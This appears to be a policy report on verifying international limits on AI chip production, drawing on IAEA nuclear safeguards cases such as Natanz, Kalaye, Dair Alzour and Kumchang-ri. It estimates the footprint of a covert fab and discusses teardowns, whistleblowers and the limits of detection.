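The pilot line at Rapidus, a Japanese company trying to start making 2-nanometre chips, gives an idea of how small a hidden fab could be. It had more than 200 machines by mid-2025. An older process without EUV might need fewer kinds of machine, but it would repeat more of the patterning steps. If a hidden fab had 200 machines and each took up 25 to 50 square metres, including the space around it, the cleanroom would cover 5,000 to 10,000 square metres. For comparison, imec, a Belgian research centre that develops advanced processes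 but does not mass-produce chips, has about 12,000 square metres of cleanroom.

The size of the plant therefore depends on the minimum set of tools it needs, not on how much it produces. A hidden fab making 10,000 accelerators a year would be nearly as large as one making 100,000, and one making 500,000 would not be much larger.

Power follows the same pattern. Published estimates put the electricity for a 7-nanometre process without EUV at roughly 1.5 kilowatt-hours per square centimetre of wafer, or a little over 1,000 kilowatt-hours per wafer. At 3,100 wafers a year, that would average only 0.4 megawatts. But those estimates assume a busy factory. Most machines keep their pumps and heaters on while they wait, and the fans that clean the air run constantly. If 200 machines draw 25 kilowatts each and the building's systems draw as much as all the machines combined, the fab uses about 10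 megawatts.

The table compares such a fab with the small centrifuge plant. The nuclear figures for area, power, staff and cost come from Habib and the passage by Kemp. The fab figures are rough extrapolations from published data about much larger plants and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

| | Centrifuge plant, one bomb a year | Fab, 100,000 accelerators a year |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | About 500 m² | Cleanroom of 5,000–10,000 m², with service floors above and below |
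| Power | About 0.2 MW | About 10 MW |
| Water | Very little | At least 70 m³ a day |
| Gases | Uranium hexafluoride, almost none of which escapes | Nitrogen in bulk, plus toxic and fluorinated gases |
| Staff | A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians | Several hundred |
| Equipment cost | As little as $20 million | Perhaps $2 billion |

The water figure assumes the commonly published 8 cubic metres per wafer. Actual use would be higher because some equipment needs water between batches. The cost figure assumes an average of $10 million per machine and excludes the building. Some machines might be second-hand, which would make them cheaper but harder to keep running.

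The fab is ten to a hundred times larger on every measure, but it is still not a large building. A 5,000-square-metre cleanroom would fit inside the main hall at Kangson, and either underground hall at Natanz could hold five.

### What a fab shows to the outside

An analyst who studies a finished fab from above has several things to look for:

- a tall building with few windows, because the cleanroom sits between a floor of pumps and a floor of fans
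- exhaust stacks and the equipment that treats toxic gases
- large tanks for nitrogen, hydrogen and other gases, or a tower beside the building that separates nitrogen from the air
- a treatment plant for waste water, which contains fluoride
- two independent power supplies, because even a short power cut can ruin the wafers in process

Large commercial fabs have all of these signs. A small fab could receive its nitrogen by road tanker and would have fewer stacks. The signs can't be used to tell what a fab is making, because a fab that supplies the car industry has them too.

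The gases that fabs emit do not help much either. Etching and cleaning release fluorinated compounds that stay in the atmosphere for centuries, but every fab and flat-screen maker uses them, and treatment equipment destroys most of the emissions. Inspectors can tell from a particle of 60 per cent enriched uranium what somebody did to the uranium, but a trace of carbon tetrafluoride shows only that there may be some kind of fab upwind.

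Electricity records would be more useful if the suspected country shared them. Ten megawatts of steady demand stands out from the demand of shops and offices, which use less power at night. But Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, paper mills and chemical plants alongside fabs as steady users of power, so a fab hidden inside an industrial estate would be one of many such customers.

The best time to look for an undeclared fab is probably during construction, because a new fab needs deep foundations that damp vibration and a large shell that takes a year or more to build. Analysts can compare each new shell with planning documents and company announcements. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes watching industrial development for new advanced fabs, and using satellites and electricity use to check that closed fabs stay closed.

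This method fails if the owner uses an existing building, as North Korea did at Yongbyon. Old fabs and flat-screen factories already have cleanrooms, power and gas supplies. Inspectors would want a list of every large cleanroom in a country, including closed ones, with the date and purpose of any refit. The list would be long in China. The IAEA already has a comparable right to check that closed nuclear plants are still out of use.

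Kemp's idea of searching for the supporting plant also applies to fabs, but not to every supply. The fab would use very small amounts of chemicals. If each of its 125,000 exposures a year took three millilitres of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating, it would need about 375 litres a year. Its blank wafers would fill about 125 boxes. Inspectors could not pick out purchases that small from the supplies of ordinary fabs.

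Scher and Thiergart are similarly unsure whether enough raw materials are specific to AI chips for tracking them to be useful. High-bandwidth memory is a better target. At six stacks per accelerator, 100,000 accelerators would need 600,000 stacks, which come from a few companies. The hidden programme would also need a packaging line to attach them.

### Can a covert fab make frontier chips?

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that covert fabs cannot now produce frontier AI chips, because the "complexity and size" required make building one infeasible. They expect this to remain true for some years but do not estimate how large such a fab would have to be. They add that the obstacle will shrink as dangerous AI comes to need less computation. Even then, they think a covert fab would be larger and easier to find than the hidden data centres inspectors would be looking for at the same time.

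The estimate above does not support their argument about size. A government that can build underground halls like those at Natanz could easily hide a building with 10,000 square metres of cleanroom and a 10-megawatt power supply, or put it in an industrial estate where it would not attract attention.

The argument about complexity is much stronger. A hidden fab needs masks, spare parts, memory, packaging, a couple of hundred machines from companies that keep sales records, and several hundred people who know how to make the process work. Rapidus had government money, open help from IBM and machines from the world's leading suppliers, and it still sent about 150 engineers to IBM's research fab in New York State to learn the process. The conclusion that a covert fab is infeasible looks right for a country with no chip industry.

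China is different because it already has the people, the machines and working processes. A covert fab would need only one or two immersion machines, and the government could move a small share of those it owns to an unlisted building. Such a fab would be difficult and wasteful, but the reasons Koopmanschap and Barten give do not rule it out. They suggest tracking chipmaking equipment to strengthen controls on fabs in the future, though for China inspectors would need that tracking from the start.

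Their second argument, that a lower computing threshold would make covert fabs easier to build, holds only if older processes become good enough. If the fab still needs the same process, it needs the same 200 machines whether it makes 1,000 or 100,000 accelerators a year.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s use about 10 megawatts, roughly the same as the hypothetical fab, so a data centre is a bigger target than the fab only if it holds more chips than that. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would use about 100 megawatts. Satellites can probably find a site that large, because its cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of its size. Inspectors might then discover the fab by asking where the chips came from.

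They would lose that clue if the owner divided the chips among many small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a site with 1,000 H100s needs only air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. One year's output of 100,000 chips would fill a hundred such sites. The fab would then be the only large target left, and inspectors would need to find it before it had shipped many chips.

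### Would somebody talk?

Scher and Thiergart consider it very difficult to build a chip supply chain in secret and suggest that international rules with whistleblower programmes "may be sufficient for detection". They make this claim in a short note beside their entry on intelligence gathering and do not develop it. Elsewhere they assume that the cheater is a well-resourced government, which is the hardest case for whistleblowing.

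The number of staff favours the inspectors. Suppose that each employee has a chance p of reporting the plant in a given year, independently of the others. With N employees, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each employee has a one in a thousand chance of exposing the site in a given year, a centrifuge plant with 40 staff has a 4 per cent chance of exposure each year. A fab with 500 has a 39 per cent chance each year and a 78 per cent chance over three years. If fear or loyalty reduces each employee's chance to one in ten thousand, the fab's yearly chance falls to about 5 per cent. Governments choose the staff of secret projects for their loyalty and watch them closely, so the lower figure may be more accurate in the places that matter most. The employees' chances are also not independent, because the same threat discourages all of them.

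Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's secret plutonium plant at Dimona, gave his photographs of the plant to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent eighteen years in prison. Israel is not a member of the NPT, so he was not exposing a false declaration, but his case shows how much one insider can reveal and how severely he can be punished. No comparable insider from North Korea's enrichment halls has spoken publicly in more than twenty years.

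The secret EUV laboratory in Shenzhen gives some support to Scher and Thiergart, because people who knew about it spoke to Reuters within about a year of the prototype's completion. They had no legal protection, and an official programme with rewards and asylum would presumably attract more informants. But the story probably reached the press because many outsiders had reasons to be interested in the project, and other projects may have stayed secret.

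Employees can also report only what they understand. A fab operator may load thousands of wafers without knowing whether they carry phone processors or accelerators, whereas everybody who works at a secret enrichment plant knows that it handles uranium. Whistleblowers would therefore be more likely to reveal an unlisted building than a forbidden product inside a listed one.

MIRI, the institute where Scher works, later replied to the objection that countries would simply cheat. Its reply combines supplier audits, satellite and power analysis, inspections and whistleblowers with checks on how known chips are used. This is easier to defend than relying on whistleblowers alone. Natanz was found through pictures, purchases and an exile group together, and none of these alone would have been enough to identify the plant and bring inspectors to it.

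### The fabs attributed to Huawei

The best-known suspected network of hidden chip plants relies on concealed ownership, not concealed buildings. In August 2023 Bloomberg reported a warning from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, that Huawei was building up a set of fabs under other companies' names so that it could buy equipment that American rules barred it from importing directly. The association counted at least two plants that Huawei had bought and three under construction, and estimated state support at about $30 billion.

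American officials acted on similar suspicions. In December 2022 the Commerce Department put Pengxinwei, a Shenzhen chipmaker run by a former Huawei executive, on its Entity List. Two years later it added several more companies that American politicians had linked to Huawei, including the memory maker SwaySure.

In May 2025 the Financial Times published satellite pictures of three sites in the Guanlan district of Shenzhen, and reported that Huawei ran one and that SwaySure and the equipment maker SiCarrier ran the other two. According to people in the industry, Huawei had helped the two companies with investors, staff and technical support. Huawei denied the connection. In August 2025 the newspaper reported that three new fabs would make Huawei's AI processors, one of them from the end of that year, but that their ownership was unclear. Huawei told the newspaper that it had no plans to launch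 its own fabs.

Anybody can find these buildings on a satellite map, but outsiders do not know who controls them, who paid for the machines or who receives the chips. The evidence consists of shareholder records, staff moves between companies, suppliers' accounts and the sites' closeness to one another. None of it is as direct as a dust sample. Huawei's denials may be true of legal ownership even if the company directs the work.

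A verifier should treat the two kinds of secrecy separately:

| | Hidden building | Hidden ownership |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders do not know | That the plant exists | Who controls the plant and takes its output |
| Example | Fordow before 2009 | The fabs attributed to Huawei |
| Useful evidence | Satellite pictures, power use, missing machines, insiders | Company records, staff movements, payments, shipments of wafers |
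| Who can usually investigate | Intelligence agencies | Auditors and customs officials as well as intelligence agencies |
| Rule that would help | A right to visit places the state has not declared | A duty on the state to declare every capable fab, whoever owns it |

Hidden ownership matters to export controls because a seller needs to know whether its customer is a front for a company on the list. It would matter less under an agreement modelled on nuclear safeguards, under which a state must declare every plant on its territory. China would have to report the sites in Guanlan whether they belonged to Huawei, SwaySure or a city government. If it omitted one, inspectors could show that the declaration was incomplete without proving who owned the plant.

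Ownership would matter again once the wafers left the fab. Inspectors would need to know which company ordered each design, who packaged the dies and which data centre received the accelerators. A chain of small companies with unclear owners could break that trail at any point. Inspectors could follow it more easily if the fab had to report who physically collected each batch as well as the name on the order.

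## Testing a suspicion and stating a conclusion

A satellite picture or an informant can lead inspectors to a building, but they still have to establish what happened inside it. Tips are often wrong in the details. The exiles who exposed Natanz in 2002 called it a fuel factory, but it was an enrichment plant. According to Davenport's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (2026), American officials told reporters in August 2026 that a hidden store in Syria held uranium ore concentrate. Inspectors found uranium metal there. The IAEA therefore looks for physical evidence and gives the state a chance to explain it before reporting a breach.

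### How inspectors analyse dust

Inspectors began wiping surfaces for nuclear particles in the 1990s, when they had to investigate a bombed site in Iraq and could not collect ordinary samples there, according to the IAEA. An article in the IAEA's bulletin sets out the procedure:

1. Inspectors take check samples before they start, which can show whether they brought any uranium in with them.
2. They wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloths about 10 cm across and seal the cloths in plastic bags.
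3. The agency's laboratories screen the cloths for radioactivity and label them with a code. They then divide the work between the agency's own laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and 16 approved laboratories around the world.
4. The laboratories measure the isotopes and enter the results in a secure database.
5. Analysts in Vienna compare the results with what the state has declared.

The code stops the outside laboratories from knowing whose dust they are measuring. Many of these laboratories belong to governments with an interest in the results.

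Laboratories usually analyse each sample in two ways. Bulk analysis measures all the uranium on a cloth together, and particle analysis measures individual particles. If a cloth held 999 particles of natural uranium and one of the same size enriched to 60 per cent, bulk analysis would show an average enrichment of 0.78 per cent instead of 0.72, which would look like a trace of very slightly enriched material. Particle analysis could find the highly enriched particle.

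One speck contains enough atoms to measure. A ball of uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about six trillionths of a gram and holds some 13 billion uranium atoms. If the uranium is natural, about 90 million of them are uranium-235. An instrument that detected one atom in a hundred would count about 900,000 uranium-235 atoms, with a random error of about 0.1 per cent.

The isotopes in a speck of uranium do not show who enriched it or how it got there. Dust can travel on second-hand equipment, and the IAEA needed two years to find out whether that had happened in Iran.

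### Kalaye Electric

Early in 2003 Iran acknowledged that the Kalaye Electric Company had made centrifuge parts at a workshop in Tehran. It told the IAEA that it had tested its centrifuges only by simulation and had never put nuclear material into one, at Kalaye or anywhere else. This was hard to believe, because Iran was already building halls for thousands of centrifuges at Natanz. But Iran did not have to declare a workshop that only made parts, so the agency could only ask to take samples there, and it appealed to Iran's stated policy of transparency.

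In March, Iran refused to let inspectors take samples. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's head, repeated the request to its board, according to IAEA (2003), and inspectors took samples on 9–12 August. By then, Iranian workers had removed walls and repainted much of the complex, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*. Iran called this normal renovation. The agency warned that the changes could make the samples less accurate, as Arms Control Today reported at the time.

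The cloths still picked up particles of both high and low enriched uranium that did not match Iran's declared material. The agency presented the results to Iranian officials on 16 September, according to its report to the board, which the Acronym Institute has reproduced. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium gas imported from China in 1991. Iran had earlier told inspectors that some of this gas had leaked from its cylinders, but it now said that its engineers had used the missing gas in the tests.

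The highly enriched particles were harder to interpret. Inspectors had found similar ones at Natanz, and Iran said they had come from contaminated imported parts, as PBS (2003) reported. This explanation damaged Iran's credibility because Iran had claimed to have developed its centrifuges without foreign help. But it was plausible, and when Pakistan let the agency examine some of its own centrifuge parts in 2005, the comparison mostly supported Iran's account.

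The samples proved that Iran had lied about testing centrifuges with uranium, but not that it had made highly enriched uranium. To find out whether it had, the agency needed parts from a third country, which had no duty to provide them.

### Dair Alzour

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. By the end of October Syria had levelled the ground and removed or buried what was left. The IAEA did not receive detailed allegations about the building until 2008. According to these, it was an unfinished reactor, built with North Korean help and not yet loaded with fuel, and three other sites were connected with it. The agency later complained that nobody had informed it in time and that Israel had used force before inspectors could establish the facts.

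Inspectors visited once, in June 2008. Their samples contained many particles of chemically processed natural uranium, along with graphite and stainless steel. Syria said the uranium came from Israel's missiles. The agency considered this unlikely because of the particles' shape and distribution. Uranium munitions also normally use depleted uranium, which has less uranium-235 than these particles had. But the graphite specks were too small to test for purity, and the steel had ordinary uses as well as nuclear ones.

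The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) tested each of Syria's explanations against other evidence, because the samples alone could not show that the building was a reactor.

| Syria's explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The building had a military purpose connected with missiles | Pictures taken after the bombing showed a central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield and a pond for spent fuel, and the building's size matched a reactor at Yongbyon |
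| The area had too little electricity for a reactor | The site had buried high-voltage equipment, and its water pumps alone used a large part of what such a reactor needs |
| The pumps supplied a civilian water plant 5 km away | Before the bombing, pipes ran from the river to the building and back; Syria connected the pumps to the water plant only afterwards |
| Syria bought barite, a mineral that improves radiation shielding, for hospital treatment rooms | The shipping papers gave the purpose as acid filtration, and Syria stopped the deliveries after the bombing |

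The agency concluded in May 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. It explained in a footnote that absolute proof of compliance or breach is not possible and that it has to draw reasonable inferences from everything it knows. It could not reach a conclusion about the three other sites because Syria would not let inspectors see them. That year its board found Syria in breach and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

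The agency estimated the reactor's heat output at 25 megawatts or more. Reactors of this kind make roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. Running at 25 megawatts for 300 days a year, this one could have made about 6.8 kg a year, most of a significant quantity.

Inspectors did not get better access until 2024, the last year of Bashar al-Assad's rule. That year they took samples at the three related sites and found processed uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). Newsday reported that some particles were typical of turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide. The government that replaced Assad promised full access, and on 17 July 2026 it told the agency about a site that no inspector had known of.

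Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said inspectors had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons* (2026). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Fuel rods made up 55 tonnes and the rest was scrap and waste, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. The Yongbyon reactor that Dair Alzour resembled holds about 50 tonnes, so Syria had roughly one full load of fuel. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) reports that excavation at the bombed site exposed cooling works consistent with a reactor.

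The 2011 judgement held up well, though the agency kept its careful wording. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, wrote that the agency had confirmed the reactor, but The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities* quotes the phrase "very likely" from the new report. On 9 September 2026 the board declared by consensus that Syria was no longer in breach.

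The investigation had still missed the fuel, 73 tonnes of natural uranium, or about seven significant quantities by the agency's measure. The uranium stayed hidden through years of satellite analysis, sampling and questions about purchases, until a new government reported it.

### Kumchang-ri

In August 1998 *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence had found a huge underground site under construction at Kumchang-ri, about 40 km from Yongbyon. Officials suspected that North Korea was building a reactor or a reprocessing plant there, in breach of its 1994 agreement with the United States. The evidence came mainly from satellite pictures of the digging.

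North Korea denied it and at first demanded $300 million for a visit. In March 1999 the two sides agreed on access. At about the same time, the United States announced more than half a million tons of food aid but denied that the aid was payment for access. That May an American team spent several days in the tunnels and found them unfinished and empty. The State Department concluded that the site contained no reactor or reprocessing plant and that the tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a reactor. A second visit a year later did not change that conclusion.

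North Korea had nine months to remove equipment, so the empty tunnels were weak evidence on their own. Their dimensions were better evidence, because nobody can quickly reshape a cavern cut to hold a reactor.

Because of the false alarm, members of Congress attached conditions to the money for the 1994 agreement, and American diplomats spent much of a year on one tunnel. North Korea also learned that the United States would give food in return for access to a suspicious tunnel. Meanwhile, it was beginning to acquire centrifuge technology, which the visitors were not looking for.

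False alarms are common when inspectors are looking for something rare. Suppose companies put up 1,000 large industrial buildings in a country in one year, and one of them is a secret fab. Analysts flag 80 per cent of fabs and wrongly flag 5 per cent of other buildings. They will wrongly flag about 50 buildings, and each flagged building will have less than a 2 per cent chance of being the fab. If they then use electricity records to rule out nine-tenths of the wrongly flagged buildings, about five will remain, which is few enough to visit. A chip agreement would need cheap follow-up checks like this and a rule against charging for access.

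### Opening a chip

The nearest chip equivalent of a dust sample is a teardown. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that sells such analyses to the chip industry, removes the package and photographs the die under a microscope. Its engineers then cut through the die and measure the transistors and wiring with an electron microscope. Wire spacing, transistor shape and materials differ between manufacturing processes, so the engineers can compare a die with others of known origin. Markings on the die and package often help to date the chip.

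| Date | Product | What TechInsights found |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | A Bitcoin-mining chip | SMIC had made it on a 7-nanometre process |
| September 2023 | Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone | SMIC had made the main processor on an improved 7-nanometre process |
| January 2024 | A Huawei laptop | TSMC had made the 5-nanometre processor, around 2020 |
| October 2024 | Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator | TSMC had made the die |
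| October 2025 | Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator | TSMC had made the dies, and Samsung and SK Hynix the memory |

The phone showed that SMIC could make advanced processors in volume without EUV machines. Some commentators had overestimated SMIC, taking the laptop's processor as a sign that the company had already reached 5 nanometres. The processor was a TSMC chip that Huawei had stored from before American rules cut it off in 2020.

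The closest case to a finding of undeclared supply came to light in October 2024, after TechInsights found a TSMC-made die in Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator. Outsiders had assumed that SMIC made the chip, because TSMC had been barred from serving Huawei for four years. TechInsights told TSMC, which told the US Commerce Department. Reuters reported that TSMC had stopped supplying the Chinese firm Sophgo after matching the die to a chip that Sophgo had ordered. Sophgo denied any dealings with Huawei, and the department put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

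The teardown showed that TSMC had made the die, but only TSMC's order records could identify the buyer. Examining one die also could not establish how many had been obtained. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that officials believed Huawei had obtained more than two million dies this way.

A teardown identifies the process used to make a chip more reliably than the building where it was made. If SMIC ran the same process in a certified fab and a secret one, the dies would look almost identical. Certified fabs could write a registered serial number into every die, so that a die without one would be suspect. A cheat might copy valid numbers, but inspectors would notice if they found two chips with the same number.

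Inspectors could estimate how many chips they need to open. If a share f of the accelerators in circulation comes from an uncertified fab, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If f is 1 per cent, inspectors would have to open about 300 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one from an uncertified fab. At $20,000 per chip, that would cost $6 million, which is cheap for a programme of this kind.

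The calculation assumes that outsiders can get hold of the illicit chips. TechInsights was able to buy Huawei's phones and accelerators because Huawei was selling them to many customers. If a government sent a secret fab's whole output to one guarded data centre, outsiders would have no chips to take apart. Renting time on the machines would not help much, because a remote user can see how fast a chip runs but not who made it. Some accelerators fail every year, and a broken one might reach a repair shop or a scrap dealer, but a careful owner would destroy them on site. Inspectors would have to get into the data centre, and a government hiding a fab has a strong reason to refuse.

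### How the IAEA combines its evidence

About once a year, IAEA analysts review everything the agency knows about each state, whether or not it has received a tip. The agency calls this State evaluation. The analysts sort the evidence into three streams: what the state reports, what inspectors find, and everything else.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) lists 24 tools that the agency uses in this work. Krawec looks for an AI counterpart to each, for both model development and computing hardware, and rates each one on technical difficulty, the institutions it needs, political support and how soon it could start. The paper discusses three in detail. The last column of the table, which extends them to fabs, does not come from Krawec.

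| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility | Fab version (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of news, papers and other public information | Public database on models, companies and hardware | High | Equipment tenders, job advertisements, building permits and papers on chip processes |
| Voluntary reports of trade and research beyond what a state must declare | Developers publish more about incidents, tests and audits | Medium | Governments report exports of chipmaking machines and HBM before a treaty requires it |
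| Itemised list of all nuclear material at a plant | Confidential list of the chips and other hardware in a data centre | Low | List of the wafers, dies and finished chips in a fab |

Krawec recommends starting with the public database, because researchers could build it without anybody's consent. The IAEA's version collects new items twice a day, tags them by country and plant, and uses AI to rank them by relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard each item, which takes five minutes to an hour a day. A database on fabs could take equally little work, but it would work best on countries where companies and newspapers publish freely. A government hiding a fab would control much of the information the database collected.

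The hardware list gets a low rating because no existing body could demand it, but it is the tool that would help most with the guarded data centre. If the owner had to list every accelerator there and let inspectors check a few, the inspectors could ask which fab had made the accelerators.

According to Krawec, the IAEA's system works because analysts check the streams against one another. Kalaye is a good example. Iran reported that some gas had leaked, the dust showed that somebody had been enriching uranium, and the exiles' press conference had first drawn attention to Iran's centrifuges. Any one of these alone would have been easier to explain away. The system did less well in Syria, where the IAEA did not suspect there was a reactor before Israel bombed it.

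Chip inspectors could compare a fab's reported wafer starts with their own pod counts and with the HBM shipments that memory companies report. A mismatch could point to missing accelerators even if inspectors did not suspect any particular building.

### What the broader conclusion asserts

The IAEA drew conclusions about 179 states for 2025 after visiting more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, Grossi told the Security Council (Anews, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026). The strongest is the broader conclusion, which requires the agency to find no sign of diversion and no sign of undeclared activities anywhere in the country. Otherwise its conclusion covers only declared material, and it may withhold even that, as it did for Iran in November 2026 (The Times of Israel, *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*).

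In the IAEA's broader conclusion, "no sign of undeclared activity" means that the agency looked and could explain everything it saw. The conclusion does not prove that no secret plant exists, and the agency does not publish a probability with it. It also does not cover work on a bomb's design that uses no nuclear material. It applies to one year, so the agency has to draw it again the next year.

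A broader conclusion leads to fewer inspections, so if a government had fooled the inspectors into reaching one, the mistake would be hard to correct.

### What an empty search is worth

A chip inspectorate could put rough numbers on its conclusion. Suppose that, before any search, inspectors think a country has a 10 per cent chance of hiding a fab, and that their search would find a hidden fab 80 per cent of the time. Among 100 such countries, ten would have a hidden fab, and searches would find eight of them. Searches would find nothing in the other 92 countries, two of which would have a fab, so the chance that a country is hiding a fab after a search finds nothing is about 2 per cent.

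If inspectors start at 30 per cent, the search misses six fabs and comes up empty in 76 countries. The remaining chance is about 8 per cent. In general, with a starting chance p and a detection rate d,

chance after an empty search = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

| Starting chance | Search finds 80% | Search finds 50% | Search finds 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2 per cent | 5 per cent | 8 per cent |
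| 30 per cent | 8 per cent | 18 per cent | 26 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 17 per cent | 33 per cent | 44 per cent |

The right-hand column shows that when a search has only a one-in-five chance of detecting a hidden fab, inspectors learn almost nothing about whether one exists by finding none.

The starting chance has to come from judgement about a country's motives and abilities. It would be close to zero for a country with no chip industry and much higher for China. Washington and Beijing would also start from very different figures for each other. Two people can therefore reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree. After a good search that found nothing, an American official who began at 50 per cent would still see a one in six chance of a hidden Chinese fab, while a neutral inspector who began at 10 per cent would consider the question nearly settled.

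### Why nobody knows the detection rate

Nobody can calculate a detection rate from the known cases, because they leave out every plant that stayed hidden. The known cases are also hard to interpret. The agency's 2011 analysis of Dair Alzour used commercial satellite pictures of the building going back to 2001. Those pictures existed for years before the building was bombed, but nobody at the agency had a reason to examine that stretch of desert. A method will succeed more often in a test, where analysts know there is something to find, than in ordinary use.

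Inspectors could learn more by testing themselves on fabs that are not secret. Suppose that one team uses satellite pictures to look for large cleanrooms in a country that cooperates, and another uses only electricity records. The first team finds 40 and the second finds 30, including 24 that the first team also found. The first team therefore found 80 per cent of the second team's cleanrooms. If it also found 80 per cent of all the large cleanrooms in the country, there are about 50 (40 ÷ 0.8). The teams found 46 between them, so they missed about four.

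This estimate is valid only if the methods fail independently, and they often will not. A small fab in an old industrial estate is hard to see from above, and its power use blends in with its neighbours'. Both teams would tend to miss the same buildings, so the overlap between their lists would make their detection rates look higher than they are. A country hiding a fab also behaves differently from one that cooperates with a test.

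Several detection methods used together are much weaker than they appear if they tend to miss the same fabs. Suppose that inspectors use three methods, each of which finds 60 per cent of hidden fabs. If the methods are independent, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6 per cent. Now suppose that a quarter of hidden fabs belong to very careful governments, and that each method finds only 15 per cent of those fabs but 75 per cent of the rest. Each method still finds 60 per cent overall, but the three together now miss about 17 per cent, and most of the missed fabs belong to the careful governments.

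Searching again next year does not solve this either, because a building that looked like a warehouse this year will still look like one unless the owner makes a mistake or the inspectors try a new method.

The best protection is to choose methods that the suspected government cannot defeat all at once. It can censor the press, frighten its employees and withhold electricity data, so three methods that depend on those sources may fail together. It has much less control over the records that ASML and SK Hynix keep abroad, so inspectors gain more from one of those records than from another source inside the country.

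## When access is refused: Iran from 2018 to 2026

Inspectors can assess the value of a search only if the government lets them carry it out. In 2018 Iran accepted closer inspection than any other country. By November 2026 it was keeping the IAEA out of every declared nuclear site except the Bushehr power station. War explains part of the change, but Iran had withdrawn much of the inspectors' access before the attacks on its plants.

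### Uranium traces at four places

President Trump took the United States out of the 2015 nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Iran kept to them for another year. From mid-2019 it broke them one after another, and in April 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

A separate dispute began in September 2018, when Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN that Iran had a secret nuclear warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran. By early November satellite pictures showed people scraping and landscaping the ground there. Inspectors took samples there in February 2019, and the next year they visited two more places that Iran had not declared. The table gives the IAEA's assessment of these three sites and a fourth, from its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic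 of Iran* (2025).

| Place | What the agency thinks happened there | What it could still find |
|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Workers drilled a disc of uranium metal into flakes and treated the flakes chemically | Nothing worth sampling, because Iran had levelled the site in 2003–04 |
| Varamin | A pilot plant processed uranium ore from 1999 to 2003 | Man-made uranium particles, 16 years after Iran demolished most of the buildings |
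| Marivan | Explosive tests in preparation for using neutron detectors | Depleted uranium particles, for which Iran offered a possible explanation in 2023 |
| Turquzabad | Storage of nuclear material, contaminated equipment or both | Several kinds of particle, some of them low enriched uranium |

The agency thinks containers from Varamin ended up at Turquzabad. But as far as the agency knows, nobody enriched uranium at Varamin, so the enriched particles must have another source. The agency also thinks some containers left Turquzabad intact in 2018 for an unknown place. Iran replied that workers had dismantled all the containers there and promised evidence, which it never sent. It denied any nuclear work or storage at either location. In a 2025 reply that the IAEA circulated, Iran blamed the contamination on sabotage.

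The agency stopped pursuing Lavisan-Shian in 2022 and Marivan in 2023, but it did not change its view of what Iran had done there. At Lavisan-Shian it stopped because Iran had supplied too little information and had cleared the ground. A government can therefore end an inquiry without answering the agency's questions if it destroys the evidence.

### The end of monitoring

On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the other monitoring it had accepted under the deal. Inspectors lost complementary access, which had let them find the particles, and could no longer visit the workshops where Iran made and assembled centrifuges. Iran also repeated its 2007 decision to stop giving early notice of new plants, and the agency again objected.

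At first Iran left the agency's cameras running in the workshops but kept the recordings, and said it would hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions. In June 2022, after the agency's board had criticised its lack of cooperation, Iran had the cameras removed. In September 2023 it barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. The safeguards agreement allows a state to do this, but the agency complained that Iran's use of the right had seriously damaged its work.

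By May 2025 the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuge production, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). If inspectors returned now, they could count only the centrifuges Iran showed them. If Iran had made only 200 advanced centrifuges a year since February 2021, the rate the 2015 deal would eventually have allowed, it would have about 1,150 that nobody had counted. A secret plant would need about 900 to produce one bomb a year.

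Inspectors could still measure the uranium itself until June 2025, when they lost their ordinary access to the declared enrichment plants.

### June 2025

The board had asked in November 2024 for a full assessment of the undeclared sites. The resulting report, dated 31 May 2025, concluded that three of them had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s, as quoted in Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025), the report was the agency's first to link all four sites directly.

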